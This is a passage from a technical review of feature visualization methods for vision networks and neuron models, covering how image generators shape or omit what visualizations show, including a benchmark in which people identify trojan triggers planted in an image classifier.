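| DiffExplainer | 16.53 | 14.66 | 15.34 |
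| Guided diffusion | 15.81 | 15.53 | 16.20 |

Zhou and colleagues adjusted each method until its activation was comparable to that of the four best photographs in ImageNet, so that they could compare how the pictures look at a similar activation. In the last column, MACO is just ahead of guided diffusion, and prompt search is behind. These differences show how closely each method was tuned to the target, so they don't rank the methods. For the two individual features, MACO and DiffExplainer swap places.

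Ranking the methods by strength would require running each one as far as it can go with the same amount of computation. The lower average for prompt search could mean that text cannot express some features well enough to reach the target, or it could equally mean that the tuning stopped a little early. The table shows that a guided diffusion model can reach about the same activation as a search without a generator, at least when neither is pushed further.

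### Testing the images on a second model

A search can exploit quirks of the network it runs on, so it is also useful to measure how strongly an image activates a network that wasn't used to make it. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) compares diffusion images with images from a pixel search in this way.

The units come from models of V4, a mid-level visual area of the brain. Each unit predicts how strongly one of 1,244 neurons, recorded in macaque monkeys in earlier work, responds to an image. The models use two architectures. The "Gaussian" model takes its features from a ResNet already trained to recognize objects and reads each neuron's response from a fixed place in the image. The "Attention" model learned its features from the neural recordings alone and can shift the place it reads from. The Attention model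 predicted the recorded responses to unseen images 12% better than the Gaussian model.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used two methods to generate images for 90 neurons that both models predicted reasonably well. One was gradient ascent on pixels, with the gradient blurred to suppress noise. The other steered a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using a gradient computed at each denoising step on an estimate of the finished image. Both methods produced greyscale images with the same overall strength of pixel values, so one of the objections to the XDream ratios does not apply here. They kept the best of three attempts for each neuron and method.

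The activations were measured on models trained separately from the ones that had guided the search. Each side of the comparison used five models.

| Images made on | Images tested on | Pixel search | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Separately trained Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Separately trained Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |

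The diffusion images gave higher average activations in all four cases. The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in the other rows are statistically significant and range from 19% to 39%. Both methods used gradients, so this comparison is more informative about normal feature visualization than XDream's comparison with raw pixels.

This doesn't contradict the inequality, because none of these numbers measures the activation of the models that guided the search. The pixel search may well have produced higher activations in those models by exploiting details that the second group did not share. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expected pixel searches on complex models to overfit in this way.

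Whether better transfer means greater faithfulness depends on what the image is supposed to explain. Here the models stand in for a neuron. Two models fitted to the same recordings are more likely to share the neuron's properties than accidents of training, so an image that excites both is a better guess at what the neuron responds to. But for someone studying one particular network, those accidents are part of what determines its responses. An image that excites only that network may correctly show something odd that the network does, and a generator that excludes such images would hide it. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues mention a related objection from earlier work, that adding priors can obscure a model's biases.

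Transfer also reveals little about invented detail. If a generator adds grass behind the stripes, and neither model responds to grass, the image will activate both as strongly as it would without the grass. More generally, diffusion images should transfer because both architectures learned from photographs or from responses to them, so their predictions should agree best on images that resemble photographs. Any prior that keeps the search near such images could improve transfer, whether or not the unit responds to everything in the picture.

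Pierzchlewicz and colleagues found that their diffusion images usually preserved the preferred feature that an earlier pixel search had shown for the same neuron. Because the pixel search had no generator to supply objects or scenery, this agreement is good evidence that the shared feature comes from the model of the neuron. Diffusion images made with the Attention model covered a slightly smaller area on average than those made with the Gaussian model. The neurons and the diffusion prior were the same, so this difference must come from the neuron models or from the settings used to steer the diffusion towards them.

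A claim that generated images strongly activate a unit is partly circular without an independent test. In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023) steered Stable Diffusion towards regions of the human visual cortex using an encoder, a model that predicts brain-scan responses from images, and then used the same encoder to select the best results. For one person, an automatic classifier assigned 77% of the top 100 generated images to the category that the target region was known to respond to most strongly, against 53% of the 100 photographs with the highest measured response. The generated images are clearer examples of the category, but their high activations are predictions from the encoder that guided them.

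Recording from real neurons avoids the circularity but weakens the comparison with photographs. In 2019, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used XDream on neurons in macaque visual cortex, with spike counts in place of unit activations. By Xiao and Kreiman's summary, the generated images drove neurons more strongly than a large set of natural images did. However, an experimenter can typically show a neuron only 100 to 10,000 pictures, and for the goldfish unit the best of 10,000 photographs reached just 76% of the activation produced by the best in ImageNet. Neurons' responses to the same image also vary from one showing to the next. When Xiao and Kreiman added comparable noise to artificial units, XDream's images still drove units in CaffeNet's conv4 and fc6 layers more strongly than any ImageNet photograph, but in the output layer they did no better than random photographs. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues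 tested their diffusion images on models of V4 neurons and expect the real neurons to respond similarly.

### From a strong response to a preferred feature

People often infer from these measurements that an image that strongly activates a unit shows the feature the unit responds to most. This inference relies on several assumptions, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

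One assumption is that the image activates the unit strongly. Generated images usually do, compared with the best photograph in ImageNet. A relative activation well below 1 suggests that the generator or the search missed something. This is the case in the two early Inception layers, so pictures made there with the fc6 generator deserve little trust. But a high activation doesn't mean that the image is specific to that unit. It may activate others just as strongly, as happened with the hartebeest and impala units.

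A unit may not have a single preferred feature for the image to show. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search from ten random starting points, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%. The images differed in their pixels but shared colours and shapes, which suggests that one search gives a fair idea of what the others would find. Xiao and Kreiman also took pairs of separately optimized images and generated the image halfway between each pair's codes. In CaffeNet's fc6 and output layers, these halfway images activated the units less than either original but more than most photographs. The strongly activating images may therefore form separate groups, in which case no single image represents them all, or they may form a curved set that the straight line between two codes passes outside.

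The weakest assumption is that the part of the image a viewer notices is the part that raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues saw no correlation between activation and recognizability, which fits this doubt, but they mention it in one sentence and give no figures, so it is weak evidence on its own. Comparing papers gives another reason for doubt. With the fc6 generator, Nguyen and colleagues got their best pictures for CaffeNet, worse ones for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, yet XDream used the same generator to produce super stimuli in ResNets with 152 and 269 layers. The searches differ in other ways, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that poor gradients in deep networks might explain the drop in quality. Even so, a generator can activate a network strongly without drawing clear pictures for it. For example, XDream's image for a "loudspeaker" unit has features reminiscent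 of loudspeakers but no realistic loudspeaker.

An activation is also a single number for the whole image, so finding how much each part contributes takes further tests, such as repainting. Xiao and Kreiman caution that the image with the highest activation does not separate the features a unit is tuned to from the changes it tolerates or from the influence of context. They suggest looking at the thousands of images that XDream tries during its search, since each has an activation and together they cover weak, moderate and strong responses. Comparing two of these images that differ mainly in one respect could reveal more than the highest-scoring image does.

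Finally, the argument assumes that what drives a unit to its highest activation also explains its responses to ordinary photographs. This is in doubt when a generated image activates the unit more than any photograph does. Suppose the best goldfish photograph gives each of two units an activation of 40. The first unit reaches 72 for an image crammed with orange scales, and the second reaches 72 for a goldfish covered in a fine texture that no camera would record. The first image exaggerates something that matters in photographs. The texture in the second image is part of what the unit responds to, but it never affects the unit's response to a photograph. Both images have a relative activation of 1.8, so the ratio can't be used to distinguish these cases. There is also evidence that networks process optimized images differently from photographs.

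Weaker guidance can keep generated images from driving a unit harder than any photograph does. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues generated images for 150 V4 neurons at four guidance strengths and found that the predicted response rose with the strength. By choosing the strength, they could make natural-looking images whose activations were similar to those of highly activating photographs. However, such images bring back the difficulty with the lawn mower.

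## What a generator cannot draw

If a generator cannot draw something, its pictures will never show that a unit responds to it, however strong the response, as with the checkerboard that has zero probability under the prior. Real generators have gaps for several reasons. A generator learns to draw what its training images contain, and it learns rare things badly. If it works by inverting another network's features, a search can control only what those features record. The search also has to control the generator through an input, such as a list of numbers or a sentence, and may not be able to reach every image the generator can draw.

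If a generator rarely draws something, stronger steering can bring it out. If a sentence cannot describe it, a different interface can reach it. If it is outside the generator's range, only a different generator helps. The finished pictures look the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell from them which remedy is needed.

### Content that generators leave out

One way to find gaps in what a generator draws is to compare how often things appear in its images and in photographs. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for four generative image models, using a sparse autoencoder to split images into 32,000 visual concepts. All four models under-represent some concepts and over-represent others, but under-representation is more common and more extreme. The gaps differ between models, so the choice of generator affects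 which units' preferences the visualizations fail to show.

Image generators are known to draw rare subjects poorly. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) notes that diffusion models often draw a generic bird well but a Mountain Bluebird badly, and links this to how few examples of rare subjects the training data contain. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tests Stable Diffusion on rare classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. With a standard form of guidance, precision was 0.70, which means that roughly 70% of the generated images fell within the region occupied by real ones. Recall was only 0.15, which means that roughly 15% of the real images fell within the region occupied by generated ones. The best version of the paper's own method raised recall to 0.19. Most of the generated images were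 therefore plausible, but they covered a small part of the variety in the photographs. If a unit responds to one of these species in an unusual pose, its visualization could easily show the usual pose instead.

Generators also have trouble with unusual combinations. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that SDXL and FLUX-schnell generally struggle to give objects unusual attributes. When prompted for a smiling rose, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a complete rose without a smile. The paper attributes the problem to training on conventional images. This is a problem for feature visualization because finding out whether a unit responds to stripes or to grass requires images that have one without the other.

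These tests used prompts, so a failure may come from the prompt and not from the generator's range. *ADAPT* (2026) cites earlier work that produced rare concepts by using a few reference images to choose the starting noise. The model could already draw those concepts, but ordinary prompts with random noise seldom produced them. A diffusion model starts from noise with as many values as the image, or compressed image, it produces, so the images it seems unable to draw are more likely to be very improbable than strictly impossible.

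The clearest evidence that image generators leave things out comes from an older kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to fool a discriminator. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared 10,000 images from each GAN with 10,000 real photographs. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 object classes and measured the average area each class covered. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. Among three GANs trained on bedrooms, StyleGAN matched the photographs best but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. The training photographs contained these things, so missing data cannot explain the gaps. Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN can skip classes that are too hard to draw and still produce images of high average quality.

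Low counts show only that a GAN rarely draws people. To find out whether it can, Bau and colleagues took photographs with people in them and searched for the closest image the GAN could produce. Searching through the whole generator $G$ tends to get stuck, so they searched over the input to its later layers, $G_f$. Everything $G$ can draw, $G_f$ can draw too:

$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f)$$

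$G$ therefore cannot draw anything that $G_f$ cannot draw. In the closest matches, large human figures were missing, and the scene continued where they had stood. Failing to find a better match doesn't prove that $G_f$ cannot draw the figures, particularly because the search penalized inputs far from those the early layers normally produce. But the same method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the missing figures.

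Suppose a unit in a scene classifier responds to people in front of churches. A search through this GAN for images that activate the unit would return clean pictures of churches without people. Because the GAN leaves people out instead of drawing smudges in their place, the viewer would have no sign that anything was missing.

### Using one network's generator on another

The 2016 generator turns the output of CaffeNet's fc6 layer back into images. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it also works for other networks and judged the pictures by eye.

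| Network visualized | Architecture | Training data | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | The one the generator inverts | ImageNet | Best |
| AlexNet for places | Nearly identical to CaffeNet | 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of place | Good |
| Video-action network | Heavily modified CaffeNet | 13,320 videos of 101 human actions | Decent, but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | 22 layers | ImageNet | Worse than CaffeNet's |
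| ResNet | 50 layers | ImageNet | Worse than GoogLeNet's |

The places network differs from CaffeNet mainly in its training data, and its pictures were good. A generator trained on ImageNet, where most photographs centre on an object, can evidently draw scenes well enough for this purpose. The video-action network differs from CaffeNet in both architecture and data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its pictures may be weaker because its architecture is very different from CaffeNet's, or because people performing actions are very different from ImageNet's objects, but the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

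GoogLeNet and ResNet were trained on the same photographs as CaffeNet, so their training data cannot explain the decline. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that quality may fall as a network's architecture becomes less like the one the generator inverts, or that gradients may deteriorate as they pass back through a deep network. Both explanations fit, because the three networks become deeper and less like CaffeNet in the same order. XDream succeeded with the same generator on even deeper ResNets without using gradients, which shows that the generator can at least draw images that excite such networks.

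Building a generator from ResNet's features would help to settle whether similarity or depth matters most. ResNet's pictures should improve and CaffeNet's should get worse if similarity matters most, but ResNet's should stay poor if depth does. Nguyen and colleagues considered training a new generator for each network but decided it would take too many resources.

Nguyen and colleagues also visualized versions of CaffeNet trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet. These networks classified their training images perfectly but reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new ones, compared with 57.4% for the normally trained network. Their pictures were recognizable but worse than the normal network's. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that picture quality partly reflects how well a network generalizes. However, the generator inverts a well-trained CaffeNet, and an overfitted network's features are probably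 less like that network's. The worse pictures could therefore also come from a poor fit between generator and network.

The generator drew faces of people and other animals poorly even for CaffeNet's own units, in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers. Nguyen and colleagues compared its pictures of units from all eight layers with pictures of the same units made by an older method with hand-made priors. Apart from these faces, the two sets of pictures often showed the same feature for a unit, and the generator's colours and textures were more realistic. Because the units were the same, the difference in the faces must come from the priors or the searches. The older method starts from an average of real photographs, so part of any face it shows may come from those photographs.

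A shortage of human faces in the training data could explain why the generator draws human faces badly, but not why it draws animal faces badly. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) points out that ImageNet contains some faces but has no category for them. ImageNet does, however, have over a hundred breeds of dog. Another possibility is that fc6 does not record exactly where each part of an image is. This would harm faces more than fur, because even a slightly misplaced eye spoils a face.

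### Is CaffeNet's own generator circular?

The best pictures of CaffeNet come from a generator whose training used CaffeNet for both the input codes and the features used to check its images. This raises the question of whether such a generator can reveal anything about CaffeNet that its makers did not put in.

Let $E(x)$ be the fc6 output for an image $x$. A unit $h$ in a later layer depends on the image only through this output, so its activation can be written $a(x) = f_h(E(x))$, where $f_h$ is the part of CaffeNet between fc6 and the unit. Suppose the generator inverts fc6 perfectly, so that $E(G(y)) = y$ for every code $y$ that some image produces. Then for any image $x$,

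$$a\big(G(E(x))\big) = f_h\big(E(G(E(x)))\big) = f_h(E(x)) = a(x)$$

For units above fc6, a perfect generator would lose no activation, because for every possible image it could produce one with exactly the same activation.

The same assumption gives $a(G(y)) = f_h(y)$, so the search doesn't depend on the generator. The unit's own connections determine the code, and the generator then draws it. $f_h$ consists of CaffeNet's last layers, which played no part in training the generator, so the choice of code isn't circular. But the generator supplies everything in the picture that fc6 doesn't record.

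The generator's training weakens the claim that coherent pictures show that CaffeNet captures the global structure of objects. The generator learned to turn fc6 codes into coherent photographs, so it would tend to draw a coherent picture for any ordinary code.

The real generator is imperfect. It learned from codes of photographs, but the search may reach codes that no photograph produces, where $E(G(y))$ could be quite different from $y$. The argument also fails for other networks, and for CaffeNet's units below fc6. These units may respond to fine textures that fc6 doesn't encode, which the search can't adjust directly. This could partly explain why pictures of GoogLeNet and ResNet were worse. The good results for the places network, which has its own weights, suggest that a rough similarity to CaffeNet is enough.

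### What a prompt cannot reach

Methods that search for a prompt have another limit, the information bottleneck that Zhou and colleagues describe. For each prompt $c$, a text-to-image model draws images from a distribution $p(x \mid c)$. A prompt search can only return one of these distributions, and the tilted distribution $q_\beta$ is usually not among them.

The cost follows from the earlier derivation. If $q_\beta$ has mean activation $m$, then any distribution $q$ with a mean activation of at least $m$ satisfies

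$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \geq \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

The last term is the extra distance from the prior that results from a prompt's distribution differing from $q_\beta$. The formula doesn't give its size in practice. It should be small when some phrase describes what the unit responds to, as "candle" does for a class output. It may be large for an internal feature that responds to a particular curve or to several unrelated things. Zhou and colleagues use this difference to explain why prompt search can succeed on class outputs and fail on internal features.

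The evidence for this failure is suggestive but limited. DEXTER, which searches for actual words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like patterns, while the other methods reached about 15. The paper reports that DEXTER was often unstable on such features but gives a figure for only this one. DiffExplainer's soft prompts, which aren't limited to real words, matched the other methods' activations, so the restriction to real words seems to cause much of the failure.

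Zhou and colleagues argue that soft prompts distort the pictures too. For many features, DiffExplainer's images differed in content from the most activating ImageNet photographs, from MACO's images and from the images made by their own method. But DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while their method used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The comparison therefore changed both the generator and the way it was steered, and a model trained on ImageNet is more likely to produce images that resemble ImageNet photographs. Steering a single diffusion model both ways would be a fairer test.

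Text can also add content that the unit never asked for, as in the great white shark experiment, where the subject changed while the activation hardly moved. The four published pictures have these values:

| Feature activation | Match to the text |
|---|---|
| 16.8 | 4.2 |
| 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 17.7 | 31.3 |
| 16.1 | 40.8 |

Zhou and colleagues added the text score to direct steering by the feature, so this was not a prompt search. But in a prompt search, too, fixing the activation leaves much of the picture undetermined, and whatever else the winning prompt implies will help to fill it in. The effect also occurs without language. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the text score with pixel-by-pixel similarity to a reference image, the pictures came to resemble the reference at about the same activation.

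### Swapping the generator

Comparing two generators on the same unit is the most direct way to see what each one leaves out. Zhou and colleagues took a step in this direction by replacing an ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. They used 100 randomly chosen features, few of which are likely to have anything to do with faces. One quality measure fell to 0.48 with the face model, but this was still above the scores of two established methods, MACO (0.42) and DiffExplainer (0.33). Evidently, a quality score cannot be used to detect that a generator is unsuited to a feature. The comparison gives no activations for the face model, so it is unknown whether its pictures excited the features at all.

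Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared two image generators on neurons in macaque monkeys. They used the fc6 generator, which they call DeePSim, and BigGAN, a GAN that draws ImageNet objects from a code of 256 numbers. BigGAN's images are far more realistic, with a Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet (lower is better) of 10, against 197 for the fc6 generator. But when Wang and Ponce searched each generator for the closest match to random photographs, the fc6 generator reproduced the photographs much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was. These searches suggest that BigGAN can draw a narrower range of images than the fc6 generator, even though its images are more realistic.

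For each recording site, Wang and Ponce searched both generators at once, alternating the images so that changes in the animal's state affected both searches equally. They counted a search as successful if the neurons fired significantly more at the end than at the start.

| Visual area | Successful with the fc6 generator | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
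| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and its neurons are usually described as responding to edges at particular angles. BigGAN does not readily draw images without objects, which may be why it failed in V1. Someone who used only BigGAN might have concluded that these neurons could not respond more strongly than they did to its images. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later area involved in recognizing objects, the two generators did about equally well.

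Artificial networks gave a different result. The fc6 generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, including the final classification layer, whether or not the search used gradients. In one ResNet-50, the gap was smaller in the last layers. BigGAN's more realistic images therefore produced lower activations, even in units trained to recognize the kinds of object it draws.

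Swapping generators can also show what a generator has added. At one inferotemporal site, the fc6 generator produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curve in its neck. The two images drove the neurons about equally. The curve probably matters to these neurons, while BigGAN seems to have added the bird and the grass. Across the recordings, such agreement is real but weak. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of each image best predicted the firing, and the median correlation between the two generators' maps was 0.13 for the same site and about zero for different sites.

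The two generators differ in architecture, training objective and the features they work from, and Wang and Ponce did not isolate which difference matters. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021) offers one reason the fc6 generator might have the wider range. It can still produce images from codes unlike any used in its training, and these images need not resemble any object.

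### Face neurons and images without faces

Some neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex fire much more for faces than for other things. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues used XDream to evolve images for these neurons and found that the results didn't look like faces. They concluded that the neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, and not to faces as a category. But the images came from the fc6 generator, which Nguyen and colleagues had already found to draw faces badly, so the generator could be the reason the images didn't look like faces.

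Bardon and colleagues anticipated this objection. They used the same generator to redraw photographs of faces, searching for the codes whose images matched the photographs most closely. They showed people all the images for a fifth of a second each. Some people said whether each image contained a face, and others rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

| Images | "Yes, there is a face" | Face-likeness |
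|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| The same kind of photograph, redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator can therefore draw something that people recognize as a face, so its range does not explain why the evolved images lack one. But the drop from 4.9 to 3.1 confirms that it draws faces imperfectly, and a neuron might depend on what is lost. The paper's main text reports no neural responses to the redrawn faces. Even if the generator can draw a face, a search may not find it. Bardon and colleagues found the redrawn faces by following gradients towards a known photograph, while XDream started from noise and used only firing rates to guide its search.

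Despite these doubts, the evolved images show that face neurons can fire strongly for things that people do not see as faces. The images drove these neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images. This result holds regardless of what else the generator cannot draw. The absence of faces from the evolved images is much weaker evidence about what the neurons respond to.

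The evolved images bore some relation to faces. When "face" was one of the five categories people had to choose from, they picked it for 44% of the images from face neurons and 27% of those from other neurons. When people described the images freely, the most common word for those from face neurons was "monkey". Bardon and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded from monkeys but questioned humans, and a monkey might see faces where people do not. But people rated photographs of monkey faces at least 3, so an evolved image that clearly showed a monkey's face should have scored well above 1.6.

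Studies without evolved images also suggest that face neurons respond to parts more than to whole faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examined objects in which people see a face by accident. The neurons preferred these objects mainly because of individual parts, which did not need to be arranged like a face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic images of macaques, and found that neurons in two face-selective areas responded mostly to local facial features and very little to particular combinations. According to *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), the wider question of whether this part of the brain has special mechanisms for categories such as faces is still a central debate.

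The neuron is therefore the better explanation for why an image without a face can work so well. Whether the generator also steered the search away from faces remains unknown, but showing the redrawn faces to the same neurons would help to find out. A weak response would mean the generator loses something the neurons respond to. If the neurons responded as strongly as they do to photographs, faces and the evolved images would be about equally effective, and the search may have missed faces simply because so many other images work equally well. Repeating the experiment with a generator trained only on faces would not help, because such a generator would tend to draw a face for any neuron.

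## Tests with units whose training is known

Researchers who train a network choose what its output units learn from, so they can check visualizations of those units against the training data. The check works best when they add a property that the network needs to tell its classes apart, because they can't tell from the training photographs alone whether a lawn mower unit responds to the grass.

### Altered photographs

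Nguyen and colleagues ran such a check in 2016. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture on 2,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000. For each network, half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and half contained altered ones. For the first network, they altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rejoining the quarters in random order. For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green, which should turn green grass blue. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

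The same fc6 generator then produced pictures for both groups of output units. The pictures for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail, while those for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The comparison is well controlled because both groups share a network and a generator.

With this design, training also strongly favors units that respond to the alteration. If a network has one class for bramblings and another for blurred bramblings, blur is the only consistent difference between the two classes. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the test is also easier than the usual case, where a property may have only a small effect on a unit.

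The prior alone therefore does not determine colour, sharpness and layout. Nguyen and colleagues write in their supplement that it is "not so strong that it always generates beautiful images".

Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, knowing which group each came from, and did not report how many of the 1,000 altered units in each network gave the expected result. This hardly matters for swapped colours, which are difficult to miss, but it matters more for blur, because a search that stops early could also produce a blurry picture. Asking other people to sort the pictures without labels would have given an accuracy score.

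The experiment's conditions also suited the generator. All the units were class outputs, and the networks had the architecture that the generator inverts, though with newly trained weights. The experiment cannot be repeated directly on a unit in a middle layer, because such a unit has no training set of its own.

Each alteration affects the whole image, so almost any part of a picture would show it. The generator could evidently draw all three, even though it was trained on ordinary photographs. A unit that responds to a small mark in one corner would be a harder test.

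The experiment also does not show whether context in a visualization, such as blurred grass under a blurred lawn mower, comes from the unit or the generator. The network with swapped colours allows a partial check. Green grass under a miscoloured mower would probably come from the generator, since the unit's class contained only blue grass. Blue grass could still come from either, because a change to the code that recolours the mower may recolour everything else too.

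### Whole objects and partial views

Some of the 2016 pictures did not show whole objects. Pictures for dog units often showed only fur, and a school bus might appear at the side of the image. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether this was a fault of the method or a property of the units.

They chose five classes with this problem: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. For each, they moved all the canonical photographs, which show the object in a standard view, into a new class. They added modified copies until each of the ten resulting classes had about 1,300 images, then trained a network on all 1,005 classes. Visualizations of the units for the new classes showed canonical views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows or a standing terrier. Visualizations for the original classes, which kept the remaining photographs, looked much like the earlier ones.

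Nguyen and colleagues also counted the canonical photographs in the original classes.

| Pictures not canonical | Share of canonical photographs | Pictures often canonical | Share of canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

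The experiment shows that the generator can draw a whole bus and that the search can find one, so a limit on what the generator can draw doesn't explain the partial buses. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the original units had learned to detect diverse images, few of which were canonical.

That is plausible, but cups and joysticks have almost the same share of canonical photographs and gave different results, so the share can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps fur is enough to identify an Irish terrier, no matter how many of the photographs show the entire dog. Splitting the class would change this too, because the network would then need the pose to separate the two groups of terriers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the pictures changed along with the unit.

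The new classes also contained few original photographs. If the school bus class had about 1,300 images, 2% of them is 26, so the new class would have needed about 50 versions of each. A unit trained on so little variety might respond to a particular street as well as to a whole bus, and the pictures would not show whether it did.

### Finding a planted trigger

A stricter test is to plant a specific feature in a network and ask people who don't know the answer to identify it from the pictures. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* with trojans, planted associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that, for example, it classified a photograph as a bullfrog if a smiley emoji appeared anywhere in it.

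Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers of three types. Four were small patches pasted into photographs, and four were styles applied to whole photographs, such as the look of elephant skin. The other four were objects already in the photographs: forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts. For these, they changed only the labels, so photographs containing a fork were labeled as cicadas. Some patches and styles worked on just one class of photograph. A green star, for example, made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

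Casper and colleagues compared nine methods of making pictures. With each method, they made 100 pictures per trigger and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. One hundred people saw each method's pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. A separate group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the methods and for all nine together, averaged by type of trigger.

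| Method | Patches | Objects | Styles | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over frequencies | 12% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Picture drawn by a small untrained network | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch made from pixels | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Adversarial patch made by altering BigGAN's internal values | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Adversarial patch made by retraining BigGAN | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
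| Photographs selected using BigGAN patches | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

The first two methods are ordinary feature visualization of the output unit, without a trained generator. The others start from adversarial patches, small pictures that change the network's answer when pasted into a photograph. The fairest test of the generator compares the patch made from pixels with the one made by altering BigGAN's internal values. The two methods score almost the same when the trigger is a planted patch, but the generator raises the score from 25% to 80% when the trigger is an object. A generator trained on photographs seems to help most when the trigger is something people might photograph.

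Using a generator may even make flat graphics harder to identify. People identified the green star 73% of the time from the untrained network's pictures and 63% from the pixel patches, but only 37% and 16% from the two kinds of BigGAN patch. One would expect this from a generator that learned from photographs of objects, but the result covers only one trigger, and the methods differ in other ways.

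Using a generator does not guarantee a useful picture, even for an object. When the search altered BigGAN's internal values, 98% of people identified the fork from the resulting pictures. When it retrained BigGAN, 1% did, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so those pictures must have pointed people towards wrong answers. The failure can't be because BigGAN is generally unable to suggest forks, since the other search succeeded. Both searches change BigGAN itself, either its internal values or its weights, so they can reach images that searching over its normal input might not.

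No method helped people identify styles reliably. Changes to the whole image were easy to see in the 2016 experiment, where every training image for an altered unit had the alteration. Casper and colleagues altered only one in every 3,000 images, or about 430 of ImageNet's 1.3 million, and the target class also kept its ordinary photographs. A search can therefore excite the unit with the ordinary class and never find the style. A style that normally covers a whole photograph is also hard to show in a small patch.

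How strongly a trigger was planted does not explain whether people found it. The object triggers caused misclassification in only 31% to 43% of photographs, against 82% to 100% for the patches and styles, yet they were the easiest to identify from BigGAN's patches. Casper and colleagues caution that planted associations tend to be strong and may be easier to find than real faults, and that the results of a test with twelve triggers and multiple-choice answers could depend on details of the survey.

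As a test of faithfulness, the benchmark mainly detects pictures that omit something the unit responds to. A picture of a donut surrounded by invented scenery would get a full score unless the scenery resembled one of the wrong options. The benchmark can also penalize a faithful picture. The bullfrog unit still responds to bullfrogs, so a picture of a bullfrog correctly shows part of what it responds to but doesn't help anyone identify the emoji.

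Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the human judges with CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match. The three methods that used BigGAN had the highest scores from people but the lowest average scores from CLIP. Automatic scoring can therefore rank methods quite differently from the people meant to use the pictures.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four featured entries from a later public competition on the same network. Entrants tried to beat the earlier record of 49%, which was set by showing people the pictures from all nine methods together. The best single method had reached 47%.

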